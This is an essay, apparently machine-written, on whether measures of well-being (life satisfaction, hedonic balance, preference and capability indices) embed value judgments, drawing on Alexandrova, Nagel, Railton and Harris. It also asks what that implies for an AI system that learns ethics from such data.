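# Value judgments in the measurement of well-being, and whether an AI that learns from it can escape moral opinion

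## Well-being, its measures, and the hope of learning ethics from facts

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is what is good for a person in itself and so makes their life go well. Money is good for most people only because of what it buys, whereas pleasure or friendship may be good for someone even if it leads to nothing further. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices have spent decades measuring well-being with questionnaires, spending records and national indices. These data appeal to anyone who wants an artificial intelligence (AI) system to have sound ethics, because the system could learn from the data which conditions make human lives go well. On some philosophical views, that is a large part of what ethics is about. Critics answer that nobody can measure well-being without first judging what a good life is, so a system that learns from the measurements also picks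 up that judgment.

A judgment about what is good for someone is a prudential judgment, which differs from a judgment about what is morally right. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her salary to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for *her* is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes this point with a similar case. Giving might make her happier or leave her short of money in old age, and neither outcome would settle whether she did right. A theory of well-being also has no direct moral implications by itself. Someone can hold demanding views about which lives are good and still think it wrong to push anybody into one.

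### Theories and instruments

Since Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s, philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, preference theories and objective lists. People who measure well-being have added the ideas of life satisfaction and capability.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked while they did nothing real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than experience. Researchers can use experience sampling to measure someone's hedonic balance, the amount of pleasant over unpleasant feeling in a period. A phone app prompts the person at random moments to report their mood, and the researchers average the reports.

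Preference theorists (philosophers more often say "desire theorists") hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. The simplest version counts every preference, even an addict's morning craving for a drug that brings no pleasure, so defenders commonly correct preferences for error or give priority to those about one's life as a whole. Economists came to this view partly because they could observe people's choices but not their feelings. A typical measure of preference is willingness to pay, the largest sum a person would give up to get a thing.

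Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whatever the person feels or wants. Critics find this elitist. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list has five entries (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, or PERMA), and a questionnaire called the PERMA-Profiler gives a score for each.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall verdict on how their life is going. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, remarks that philosophers have barely discussed the theory that well-being just is this verdict, although social scientists like it. The usual instrument is the Satisfaction With Life Scale of the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues: five statements, among them "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Many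 surveys instead ask a single question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, which takes half a minute or less. The Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score each one, takes about forty minutes.

A capability is what a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea. In one of Sen's examples, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat more. A familiar measure associated with this idea is the United Nations' Human Development Index. It is a composite index, meaning statisticians weight several dimensions of life (here length of life, schooling and income) and combine them into one score.

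These accounts can disagree about the same life. Plant describes a painter, poor and miserable after constant rejection, who still firmly judges life as a painter to be better than life as an accountant would be. A hedonist would say that accountancy is better for the painter if it would make them happier. On a life satisfaction theory, it is worse because the painter would judge it worse. An economist who looked only at income would also favor accountancy, because it pays more.

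### The hope

People wanted a measure that would settle such questions without argument before the current interest in AI. In Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes policymakers of the 1990s and early 2000s who wanted a science of well-being to give them a neutral basis for policy. They found an assortment of options, and Britain's Office for National Statistics ended up with 41 headline indicators.

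For AI, the hope of learning ethics from facts becomes a choice of training target, the recorded quantity that a system learns to predict or increase. One option is to use people's moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgments about everyday situations and predicted what people would say about new ones. Such a system inherits the crowd's mistakes and has no independent way to find them. The alternative is to have the system study what makes lives go well. If moral facts are natural facts, and well-being is central to them, this system would be learning about the subject matter of ethics and could in principle detect the crowd's mistakes.

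Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives this thought a detailed philosophical basis. Railton holds that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry, and begins with what is good for a person. He imagines an improved version of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's constitution and circumstances, unlimited imagination and no defect in reasoning about means to ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. The facts about A that would lead A+ to the answer determine A's "objective interests", and a thing is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of them. For Railton, these facts make the thing good, rather than A+'s wishes.

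Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it. Milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help, so Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles and wakes up better. After a few such trips, he wants clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps with no idea why. The story illustrates two features that Railton requires of any real fact about value. The fact must hold whatever anyone thinks (*independence*), and people must be able to interact with it in ways that shape what they think and do (*feedback*). If Lonnie can learn what is good for him by trial and error, an AI system with records of millions of lives might learn much more, including things that nobody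 lives long enough to notice.

Railton says that the link between fact and value cannot be proved, offers his definition as intuitively plausible, and warns that people's wants may at any time differ greatly from their interests. Philosophers still dispute the definition, as Zhuang does in the recent *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. More important here, Lonnie's drink is a prudential matter, and Railton grants that a complete moral skeptic could accept everything up to this point. To reach moral rightness, he has to add a social point of view from which everyone's interests count equally, and that addition needs its own defense.

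In *The Moral Landscape*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argues that questions about values are really questions about the well-being of conscious creatures, a case he restated in a podcast essay, *Facts & Values* (2024). He reasons that values depend on minds that can flourish or suffer, and that minds are natural phenomena, subject to natural laws. He concludes that there are right and wrong answers about how to live, and that science, in a broad sense, can in principle find them. Harris pictures a landscape whose peaks are the heights of flourishing and whose valleys are the depths of misery, and he allows that there may be many different peaks. When critics object that well-being has no unit, he replies that sadness and boredom have none either. He also insists that a question may have an answer that nobody can yet work out. For example, economists cannot always say how to respond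 to a financial crisis, but no one infers that all responses are equally good.

Harris treats the link between value and well-being as a starting point, much as physicists start by defining their field as the study of matter and energy. A reviewer of *The Moral Landscape* in *Philosophy Now* complained that he asserts this link and disparages the alternatives instead of arguing for it. That seems a little harsh, since Harris does argue that no one could care about a supposed source of value that could never affect anyone's experience. But this shows at most that value has to make some difference to experience. It leaves open how much the painter's misery should count against the painter's conviction. Harris also wants a concept of well-being broad enough to include everything people can care about, which is too broad for researchers to turn into definite questions on a questionnaire.

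Railton has since applied his view to AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he said that ethics for AI cannot be just "opinion sampling", because average opinion has changed greatly over two or three centuries and people use morality to criticize opinions. He hoped that AI might correct some human views in ethics, as it may in medicine. He gave the example of a system caring for an elderly person who wants to hide a worrying vital sign from the doctor. Railton would want the system to consider that this preference may not be in the person's best interest.

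However, the lessons he has in mind come from social life, not from well-being surveys. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that language systems can learn grammatical structure from large bodies of text without being programmed with the rules, and asks whether similar methods could pick out the ethically relevant features of situations from human interaction. He knows that such a learner would depend on the quality of its data. In the interview, he attributed what heterosexuals believed about gay people in his youth to a "bad dataset", since few of them knew that they had gay friends and colleagues.

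Other papers deal more directly with well-being. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) considers AI systems that discover general moral patterns. On one interpretation it offers, these patterns reflect natural facts about human well-being and social functioning. On another, they are projections of human attitudes, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell from the patterns alone which interpretation is right. In *Positive Alignment*, a paper with contributors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to make human flourishing an explicit technical goal. They suggest tracking a user's sense of autonomy and competence as an early sign of benefits that take years to appear. They do not expect this to avoid value judgments. Societies disagree about what a good life is, they write, so "we cannot maintain a view from nowhere".

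In its full form, the hope of learning ethics from facts combines Railton's view that a person's good is a matter of natural fact, his idea of a machine that learns ethics from experience, and Harris's claim that ethics is about well-being. Its defenders can make a modest claim without believing that duties can be derived directly from data. They can say that a learner who studies how people's lives go can check opinions against those facts, as a doctor can check a traditional remedy against the number of patients who recover.

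*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) examines an AI whose designers assume that it can discover moral facts. The system may be able to use such facts to settle conflicts between people's values, but if none exist, it may find nothing to guide it or mistake arbitrary propositions for moral facts. Making the assumption is therefore riskier than not making it.

There is also a logical difficulty. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) invokes the principle that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. One could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values they observe in people, but people often behave badly, and a trainer who screens out the bad behavior is already applying ethical principles. Supporters of the well-being proposal also need a premise, that people's well-being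 matters morally, but it is much easier to accept because hardly any moral theory denies it. They might concede this one moral premise and maintain that everything else is a matter of fact.

### The argument against the hope

The critics direct their main argument at the "everything else". Even if well-being matters morally, they say, studying which lives go well involves value judgments. The argument has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

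1. *Measuring well-being requires a standard of well-being*, an account of what a good life is. Someone has to decide whether to record moods, purchases or years of schooling before there is anything to record. A close reading of the questionnaires and indices can test this step, because it can show what each of them presupposes.

2. *Choosing a standard is an evaluation.* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of well-being rests on reflective judgment, even one that draws on empirical evidence. Philosophical argument bears most directly here, including Alexandrova's work on "mixed claims", empirical claims with a variable whose definition presupposes a value judgment. The step would fail if statistical tests could pick out the right standard unaided. Surveys across cultures matter in another way: if people everywhere favored the same standard, the choice would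 still be an evaluation, but hardly a controversial one.

3. *The data carry that choice.* In mood reports the painter's life looks worse than the accountant's, and in life satisfaction scores it looks better. Studies that measure the same people in several ways can show how often this happens outside philosophers' examples. It may be less often than critics suppose. Plant cites the philosopher Daniel Haybron's observation that theories of well-being broadly agree about which lives are better and worse, so that a good indicator for one theory may serve for another. Where that holds, the choice of standard makes little difference to the findings.

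4. *A learner that has only those data takes the choice over.* A system that learned to raise reported mood would steer the painter toward accountancy, and nothing in its data would mark this as a mistake. Tests of AI systems bear on this step. Much depends on the word "only", since a system that has also read a library of philosophy, or can ask the painter, has other standards to set against the one in its training target.

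5. *So the learner has not escaped evaluative opinion.* What it has taken over is a prudential judgment, which becomes moral guidance once the system treats a higher score as the thing it ought to bring about. The conclusion also moves from "evaluation" to "opinion", and a realist like Railton would reject that move, since on his view some evaluations are true whatever anyone thinks. No survey or test of a model can decide this last point, which needs a philosophical argument about whether a value judgment can be more than an opinion.

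## The argument that findings about well-being contain value judgments

Ed Diener and colleagues wrote in 2008 that long commutes go with lower well-being. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, argues that this is a different sort of claim from other statistical findings, such as that long commutes go with higher spending on fuel. Nobody can test the claim about well-being without first deciding what well-being is, and she holds that this decision is a value judgment. The critics' case against learning ethics from facts depends on her being right.

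### Mixed claims

Alexandrova calls findings of this sort mixed claims. A claim is mixed if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis that one thing causes another or varies with it.
2. Researchers define at least one of its variables in a way that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about what that variable is.

The commuting claim meets the first condition because researchers can time people's journeys and check whether those with longer ones score lower on well-being. It meets the second because researchers must choose what the score measures, and that choice is a prudential judgment. Psychologists mostly choose between hedonic balance, life satisfaction and flourishing, which here means functioning well: being competent, having close relationships, achieving things and finding meaning.

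Researchers can make such a judgment without noticing. Some pick a measure because they believe it captures well-being better than its rivals. Others use a life satisfaction questionnaire because everyone in their research program does, and so rely on a judgment that the program's founders made. Alexandrova counts the resulting claims as mixed in both cases. A preference for simple or general theories does not make a claim mixed, however, because it concerns what makes a theory good rather than what makes a life good. Philosophers call such preferences cognitive values.

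The choice of standard rules out some findings before anyone collects data. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who use life satisfaction questionnaires can never discover a constant complainer whose life is in fact going well. Those who measure only feelings can never discover that a tortured artist, such as Plant's painter, is doing well. A follower of Aristotle who believes that only the virtuous can flourish, and so includes virtue in the measure, will likewise find very low well-being in a community of sociopaths. The data still affect the results in all these cases. For example, a study of commuters could find no difference between long and short journeys on any of the measures.

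Well-being is what philosophers since Bernard Williams have called a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel says roughly what happened and also condemns it, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "right" evaluate but describe very little. Saying that someone is doing well implies some facts, such as that the person is not depressed or lonely, and also that their condition is good. "Unemployment" works in much the same way, since it depends on a judgment about who is out of work involuntarily.

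Philosophers disagree about whether thick concepts undermine the distinction between fact and value, and Alexandrova tries to stay out of that dispute. On her account, a realist can read "poverty causes heart disease" literally, and an anti-realist can treat it as a convenient way of speaking. In *Representation-Affecting Claims*, a master's thesis on her work, Gost (2023) observes that in practice claims are mixed because they use thick concepts, since hardly anyone thinks researchers could measure plain "badness".

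Philosophers of science had long known that values influence research in other ways, and Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from these better-known cases. Suppose a team studies commuters because its members care about people in badly connected suburbs. Their values determined the topic, but they could have studied the same people's fuel bills for the same reason, and a finding about fuel bills would not be mixed. Values also set ethical limits on research, such as a rule against pressuring people to take part, but the team could keep or break that rule whatever it was measuring.

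Values can also matter when the evidence does not settle which theory is right. For example, commuting might make people miserable, or gloomy people might just tend to live far from work. Researchers would test these explanations by looking at stress hormones, irritability, behavior and people's own reports. If both still fitted equally well, some philosophers would allow researchers to choose between them using moral or political values. But both explanations already rely on a standard of well-being, so researchers cannot use that standard to choose.

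Values also affect how much evidence people require. When doctors suspect that a drug causes heart attacks, it makes sense to act on fairly weak evidence, because people would die if the doctors overlooked a real danger. A transport ministry could likewise require more or less evidence before acting on the commuting study, without changing what it meant by well-being.

The philosopher Uwe Peters has questioned whether mixed claims differ from choices of topic, since any mixed claim can also prompt new research. Gost replies that the two can overlap and still be different ways for values to enter science. An economist who tells a politician that inflation is bad for people's well-being makes a mixed claim but does not set a research agenda.

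### Nagel's conditional rewriting

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose book *The Structure of Science* appeared in 1961, made the classic case against mixed claims. He agreed that many descriptions of social life that seem purely factual express a value judgment, and that separating fact from value is often difficult and usually inconvenient. But in a passage that Gost quotes, he denied that the two are "fused beyond the possibility of distinguishing between them".

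Nagel distinguished two things that people call value judgments. In an *appraising* judgment, someone endorses an ideal and judges whether a thing meets it. In a *characterizing* judgment, which Alexandrova calls "estimating", someone judges only how far a thing has the features that the ideal requires. In Nagel's example, a physiologist can establish that an animal's blood meets the definition of anemia without adding that anemia is bad. Similarly, a psychologist can establish how far commuters have what hedonists call well-being without deciding whether the hedonists are right. Physicists face the same issue with "efficiency", so Nagel saw no special obstacle to neutrality in the social sciences.

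Alexandrova turns this distinction into a rule. When a mixed claim states a relation *C* involving a thick concept *T*, and *O* is some way of measuring *T*, scientists may investigate "if *T* is *O*, then *C*", but not *C* alone. The commuting claim becomes "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes go with lower well-being".

Her own example is a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Gruber and colleagues describe how positive emotions can harm problem-solving and social bonds, and conclude that happiness is not always good for well-being. In Nagel's style, they would write that if well-being is good functioning across many parts of life and over a whole lifetime, then happiness can interfere with it. A hedonist could accept this sentence and still think that well-being is only happiness, because the sentence leaves open whether well-being is good functioning.

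The rewriting also has scientific advantages. In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, an article in a student philosophy journal, Holroyd (2023) imagines an economist who asks people which class they belong to and finds a strong correlation between class and lifetime savings. If she reports a result about "class", a colleague who defines class by occupation may wrongly build on it. If she writes "if class is self-identification", the colleague will see the problem, and someone may test whether the correlation also holds for occupation.

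Franco connects the arguments of Nagel and some of his contemporaries with noncognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. Noncognitivists have an obvious reason to keep such judgments out of science. Railton thinks a person's good is a matter of fact, so he doesn't have that reason, though he could still welcome the rewriting for the sake of precision.

### Who chooses the standard

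Alexandrova objects that the rewriting only moves the value judgment to another, less appropriate stage. Somebody still has to decide what goes after the "if". A follower of Nagel might adopt the community's view, use every existing view, or let philosophers or voters decide, but she thinks none of these options is adequate.

If scientists adopted the standard of the community they study, their finding would be that long commutes reduce "that which our community calls well-being". Alexandrova replies that people disagree about well-being even within one community, and that any rule for settling the disagreement, such as a majority vote that overrides the minority, is itself normative. Her reply defeats the idea of a single community standard, but it has less force against researchers who only describe the disagreement. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Schurz notes in *Hypothetical value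 judgements* (2024) that it is a descriptive statement that some people hold certain values. If half the people in a town equate well-being with contentment and half with achievement, a researcher can report this and how commuting affects each.

Psychologists could extend this approach to every existing view of well-being, collecting conditional findings about what causes well-being if it is hedonic balance, if it is life satisfaction, and if it is flourishing. Alexandrova asks why they should stop there, since people have also held that well-being is knowledge of God, or a meditative state. Nobody can study every view, and choosing the plausible ones requires the kind of judgment that Nagel wanted to keep out of science.

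This is true, but it seems to prove less than she wants. A list of three conditional findings does not become false or evaluative because a fourth is missing. Leaving out knowledge of God is a decision about what to study, and she has already distinguished such decisions from mixed claims. The omission becomes an evaluation when someone presents the three findings as what science knows about well-being, though most readers will take them that way.

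Alexandrova expects most followers of Nagel to prefer a division of labor, in which philosophers or democratic bodies choose the standard and scientists find the facts. She objects that there is no single moment at which to hand over the choice, because value questions keep coming up as the research goes on:

- Economists who equate well-being with preference satisfaction have to say which preferences are "clean" enough to count.
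- Psychologists who study children have to separate healthy from unhealthy involvement by parents.
- Researchers who see divorce only as a loss will record the shock and loneliness just after it, while those who see it as a transformation will also follow how people cope years later.

The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* grants that scientists who leave the standard of well-being to others are being cautious and doing what they do best, but argues that even they must decide which of people's subjective evaluations matter. It concedes that a laboratory could employ an ethicist to make such decisions. Its stronger objection is that scientists would then have to set aside what they have learned about values from studying facts.

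Neither objection shows that the rewriting is impossible, because researchers can list every choice after the "if", though this will make some sentences very long. The philosopher David Ludwig has argued that the list would never end. Holroyd illustrates the argument with a sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends. The sociologist must define "religious" and "friend", and the definitions will contain further words that need defining. Holroyd replies that scientists should still state the main choices, just as a country should have laws against theft even though burglaries continue. He adds that scientists can use their knowledge of values to argue for a standard in one part of a paper and still keep the conclusion conditional.

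Holroyd thinks that scientists should rewrite their claims as Nagel suggests, but that science will still depend on values, because considerations such as simplicity and predictive accuracy cannot determine which conditional to study. This middle position seems the fairest reading of the exchange. Alexandrova's answers show that someone must still choose the standard, but not that the rewriting fails.

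People who work on well-being disagree about who that should be. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes the main camps. One wants psychologists to build measures on philosophers' theories, and another wants to start from direct measures of well-being and study what determines them. Alexandrova belongs to a group that wants to do the philosophy and the science together.

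### Recent defenses of Nagel

Brown reports in *For Values in Science* that philosophers of science who study the question have reached a near consensus, shared by Alexandrova, that science cannot be free of values, although defenses of the value-free ideal appear regularly. The defenses that bear on mixed claims accept that someone has to choose a standard, but deny either that the choice is part of science or that it is part of the finding.

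According to Holroyd, Peters suggests on Nagel's behalf that science begins only once the definitions are in place, so the choice of standard comes before science and leaves it neutral. Holroyd answers that choosing which questions to test is an essential part of scientists' work. It would be odd to say that they do it in some capacity other than that of scientist. The disagreement is largely about the word "science". It hardly matters for an AI system that learns from the results, because the results depend on the choice whether a scientist made it during the research or before the research began.

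Schurz offers a more developed defense. He divides research into the discovery of questions, the justification of answers and the application of results, and asks for neutrality only in justification. Values may decide which question scientists ask, but he argues that once they have stated it precisely, the best method of answering it depends only on what is likely to lead to the truth. He calls this *screening off*, meaning that values can affect the choice of method only through the question.

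He gives the example of a drug company that pays for research into which antidepressants work best, hoping for a favorable answer. The company's values prompted the question, but they do not determine the result, since a rigorous study may show that the drugs have only limited success.

Schurz also proposes a way for scientists to give useful advice. The user of the research supplies a goal, and the scientist replies with a *hypothetical* value judgment: if you accept this goal, you should also value this means to it. The means must be necessary or the best available, not just sufficient. (Breaking through a wall would let fresh air into a room, but opening a window is better.) The scientist must also list the side effects, because people who learn about them may find that they want the goal less than they thought. A transport minister who cared about life satisfaction could get advice on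 commuting in this form, and would remain free to reject it by rejecting the goal.

This is a sensible way to give advice, but it works only because the minister has already settled the disputed question of which standard of well-being to use. Until someone picks a standard, "What makes people better off?" is imprecise. Schurz leaves that choice to the user, and so agrees with the critics that research alone does not settle it.

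Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, identifies a gap in the definition of mixed claims that also supports Nagel's position. Early in the pandemic, Public Health England counted any death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death. Officials chose this broad definition to avoid undercounting, which they judged to be worse than overcounting. The agency's daily reports later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Under either definition, though, the claim "there were thirty COVID-19 deaths this month" can be checked by counting.

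The threshold for obesity is similar. Experts set it at a body mass index of 30 because of the health risks above that level, but the index is only weight divided by the square of height. A claim can therefore meet both of Alexandrova's conditions and still have no evaluative content. In such cases the value judgment is a reason for adopting the definition, and it is too strong to say that the finding contains a value judgment.

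Lewens does not think this defence of neutrality works everywhere, because some scientists have the job of choosing definitions. He cites a 2012 paper in which Frankham and colleagues asked which definition of a species conservation biologists should use, and argued for the one that would do most for conservation. They warned against a definition that tends to split isolated populations into separate species, because conservationists who followed it would be reluctant to let those populations interbreed, and small groups would suffer from inbreeding. The value judgment is part of the evidence for the paper's conclusion.

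Well-being research has many such debates. For example, psychologists argue in their journals about whether hedonic balance or flourishing better captures the good life, a question that no measurement could settle.

Nagel's rewriting therefore works for a single finding. A paper can state how commuting relates to life satisfaction without committing its authors to any view of the good life. But we can't use that finding to decide whether to shorten anybody's commute unless we accept that life satisfaction matters. An AI system could learn thousands of such conditionals, under every standard that psychologists have used, without adopting any judgment about which standard is right. Its developers introduce that judgment when they make one of the scores its training target.

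### Two ways of avoiding the choice

Some psychologists believe that they never choose a standard. In *Positive psychology is value-laden*, Prinzing examines this belief among positive psychologists, who study the psychological side of a good life. Seligman, who is credited with founding the field, wrote with Diener in 2004 that social science "should be descriptive and not prescriptive". In the same paper, they urged policymakers to use psychologists' measures of well-being in place of the usual economic ones. Prinzing reasonably asks how this can be mere description, since it assumes that well-being is what governments should promote.

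Diener and his colleagues gave a reply of sorts in 1998, when they wrote that they did not leave it to "kings and mandarins" to prescribe the desirable life, because their approach "allows people to define well-being for themselves". But the measure they were defending combines life satisfaction with pleasant and unpleasant feeling, so it assumes that feeling good is good for people. Prinzing notes that some people would disagree. A workaholic may gladly give up any pleasant experience for a promotion. Millions of people visit Auschwitz each year, although it distresses them, because they think such experiences belong to a rich and meaningful life.

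Prinzing thinks researchers would wrong the hedonists among their respondents if they dropped the questions about feeling and asked only about life satisfaction. People's judgments of a past experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. After years of pleasure and one bad month, a hedonist may report that life is going poorly, which is a mistake by the hedonist's own standard. Respondents also complete the Satisfaction With Life Scale in seconds, and Prinzing doubts these quick answers reflect what they would say after careful thought.

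These two points show that a life satisfaction score can misreport a person's own standard, a problem that better questions might fix. Prinzing's remaining point is harder to answer. The claim that each person ought to decide what their own well-being consists in is itself evaluative. It is popular in Western democracies, and political philosophers call it political liberalism. Diener's defense therefore replaces a judgment about what is good for people with one about how society should treat them, which is closer to a moral opinion. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn ethics without relying on moral opinions.

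The other way to avoid value judgments is to study only happiness. Psychologists would describe a state of mind and leave it to others to say whether it is worth having. Prinzing objects to this, citing experiments that Phillips and colleagues published in 2011, 2014 and 2017. Participants judged people who were alike in their psychological states but led different lives, and rated a person as happier when the person's life was morally good or meaningful than when it was less so. If "happy" named only a state of mind, the ratings should have been the same. According to Prinzing, happiness researchers also use the word in this partly evaluative way.

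The experiments are about what people mean by a word, so they do not show that a psychologist who averages mood reports is making a moral assessment. Phillips and colleagues allow that psychologists may adopt a purely descriptive definition, since a technical term need not match the everyday one. Physicists, for example, do not define light by asking people what they mean by the word.

Prinzing accepts the comparison up to a point. But people have a personal stake in happiness that they do not have in light, so they will assume that a finding about happiness concerns what they care about. If the technical definition is too far from the ordinary one, readers will misunderstand the finding, and the researchers will no longer be studying what people mean by happiness.

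A psychologist who wants to know about moods can reasonably change the subject from well-being to mood. But doing so is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn ethics from facts. We can learn something about how well lives go from a record of moods only if mood is at least part of well-being, and the record cannot establish that.

### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova does not think that scientists should therefore stop making mixed claims, but she warns of two dangers, which she calls imposition and inattention. She admits that there are no data on whether mixed claims encourage more dogmatism or wishful thinking than other claims do, so she concentrates on harms that she considers well documented in research on well-being.

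Imposition happens when scientists build into their work a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Alexandrova's example is a proposal by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues to measure national well-being by the average balance of positive over negative emotions. Citizens could fairly object if they believe a nation's well-being also includes kindness, trust, a sustainable way of life or justice.

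Inattention is failing to notice that one has made a value judgment. Economists have often treated willingness to pay as if it defined well-being and needed no defense. Alexandrova reports that an economist at the British Treasury told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Someone who presents findings this way lends the authority of science to a contestable view of the good life.

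The two dangers can occur together. Prinzing recalls that the standard American manual of psychiatry once listed homosexuality as a disorder. In his view, the mistake was that for a long time nobody seriously questioned the value judgment behind the listing. He does not fault psychiatrists for making a value judgment, since the idea of a disease always involves one. Homosexuality was removed from the manual after people began to question that judgment seriously.

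Gost shares the worry but thinks Alexandrova relies too much on her readers' intuitions about why the dangers are bad. He also expects scientists to disagree about when a definition presupposes a value judgment, and some of them have an interest in denying it. He would instead ask whether the definition makes policymakers more likely to overlook some people's legitimate interests, which he thinks is easier to settle. If it does, scientists have in effect decided whose interests count, which is not their decision to make in a democracy.

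Nagel's conditional is a good remedy for inattention, because an economist who has to write "if well-being is what people are willing to pay for" can no longer present the condition as a definition that needs no defense. The conditional does less to prevent imposition. Citizens whose government adopts average mood as its goal may know exactly what it has assumed and still have to live under the resulting policies. Holroyd therefore wants scientists, philosophers, policymakers and the public to decide together which conditionals to investigate.

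## What each measure assumes, and whether statistics can choose between them

Under Nagel's rewriting, researchers say what they take well-being to be. They rarely do so in published findings, but we can usually work it out from what they record and how they turn it into a score. Each of the five families of measures shows how well someone is doing only if some claim about the good life is true. People who reject that claim can point to lives for which the score is wrong. Even researchers who accept it have to make smaller value judgments when they design the measure, such as which moods to ask about.

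Many psychologists would reply that they use statistical tests to choose their measures. If those tests were enough to settle the choice, the second step of the critics' argument would fail.

### Life satisfaction

According to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, close to 90% of its member states ask about life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends this wording: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" It also recommends this question for surveys with room for only one about well-being. The question is meant to draw out a considered judgment rather than a report of the respondent's current mood.

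The answer measures well-being only if people's judgments of their lives determine how well those lives are going, or at least follow it closely. This assumption is attractive because it lets people decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) adds that most people care about things besides their feelings, as Plant's painter does.

But according to the same entry, a person's satisfaction with life may not match even their own view of how well they are doing. Being satisfied with your life means thinking it good enough, and people have different standards for what is good enough. A cancer patient may be more satisfied than before the diagnosis because he now values fortitude and gratitude, yet still believe that he is worse off. A contented complainer may enjoy most days and have nearly everything he wants, but give his life a 4 out of 10 because he thinks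 satisfaction is smug.

Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, divide the respondent's task into two parts: ranking one's life against other possible lives, and turning that ranking into a number. Two people can agree that one of them has the better life, yet the other may report the higher score. One reason is adaptation, as in Amartya Sen's example of a battered housewife who is happy because she has got used to her conditions. Another is expensive taste, as in Kenneth Arrow's example of someone who has learned to want rare claret and plovers' eggs. A government that helped the people with the lowest scores might help the gourmet instead of the housewife.

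Someone who thinks each person is the final authority on their own life can reply that the housewife is doing well if she says so. Plant objects that this makes well-being a matter of whim. Suppose you have studied some philosophy, and you decide one day that this is all that matters. The next day you decide that all that matters is being king of England. On this view, your life has gone from the best possible to the worst, although only your opinion has changed.

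The philosopher L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of the view, counts a person's verdict only if the person is well informed and has not been manipulated. Someone who is satisfied only because they do not know about a partner's affairs is not doing well. But this condition does not exclude the would-be king's verdict, because he has made no mistake of fact. To exclude it, researchers would have to judge which things are worth caring about, and then his own verdict would no longer settle how his life is going.

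### Hedonic balance

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, justify sampling feelings as they happen on the grounds that people make mistakes in recalling past feelings and in combining many feelings into one judgment. For the same reason, Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defined a person's happiness over a period as the average of their moment-to-moment feelings. He placed each moment on a scale from bad to good, with a zero point for moments neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

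This average measures well-being only if feelings are all that matters and an hour counts the same wherever it falls in a life. It also assumes that good feelings offset bad ones at a fixed rate, so that two hours at +2 cancel one hour at −4. Many people would deny that a pleasant afternoon makes up for an hour of agony. Others think a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle.

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective well-being and Kahneman's 'objective happiness'*, objected that Kahneman's method leaves out relevant information that people acquire only in retrospect. For example, a woman might enjoy ten years in a job and then discover that her firm had been cheating its customers. Kahneman's method would leave the record of her feelings during those years unchanged.

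The tortured artist and the workaholic both score badly on this measure, and parents may too. Alexandrova's *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* mentions a well-known study of daily life by Kahneman and colleagues, in which women in Texas did not find looking after children very pleasant. A hedonist can take this as evidence about how parenthood affects well-being, but someone who thinks raising children is part of a good life will say the study measured something other than well-being.

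People who agree that feelings are what matter can still disagree about whether averaging them over time measures well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeply distressed person who keeps so busy that most of her moments are pleasant, though she breaks down in tears when things go quiet. She has a good hedonic balance even though her overall emotional condition is poor.

Kahneman limited what he claimed for the average. In 1997 he wrote with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin that their analysis applied only where a separate value judgment had made experience the right thing to assess. By 2018 he told an interviewer that it matters much more to people to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives.

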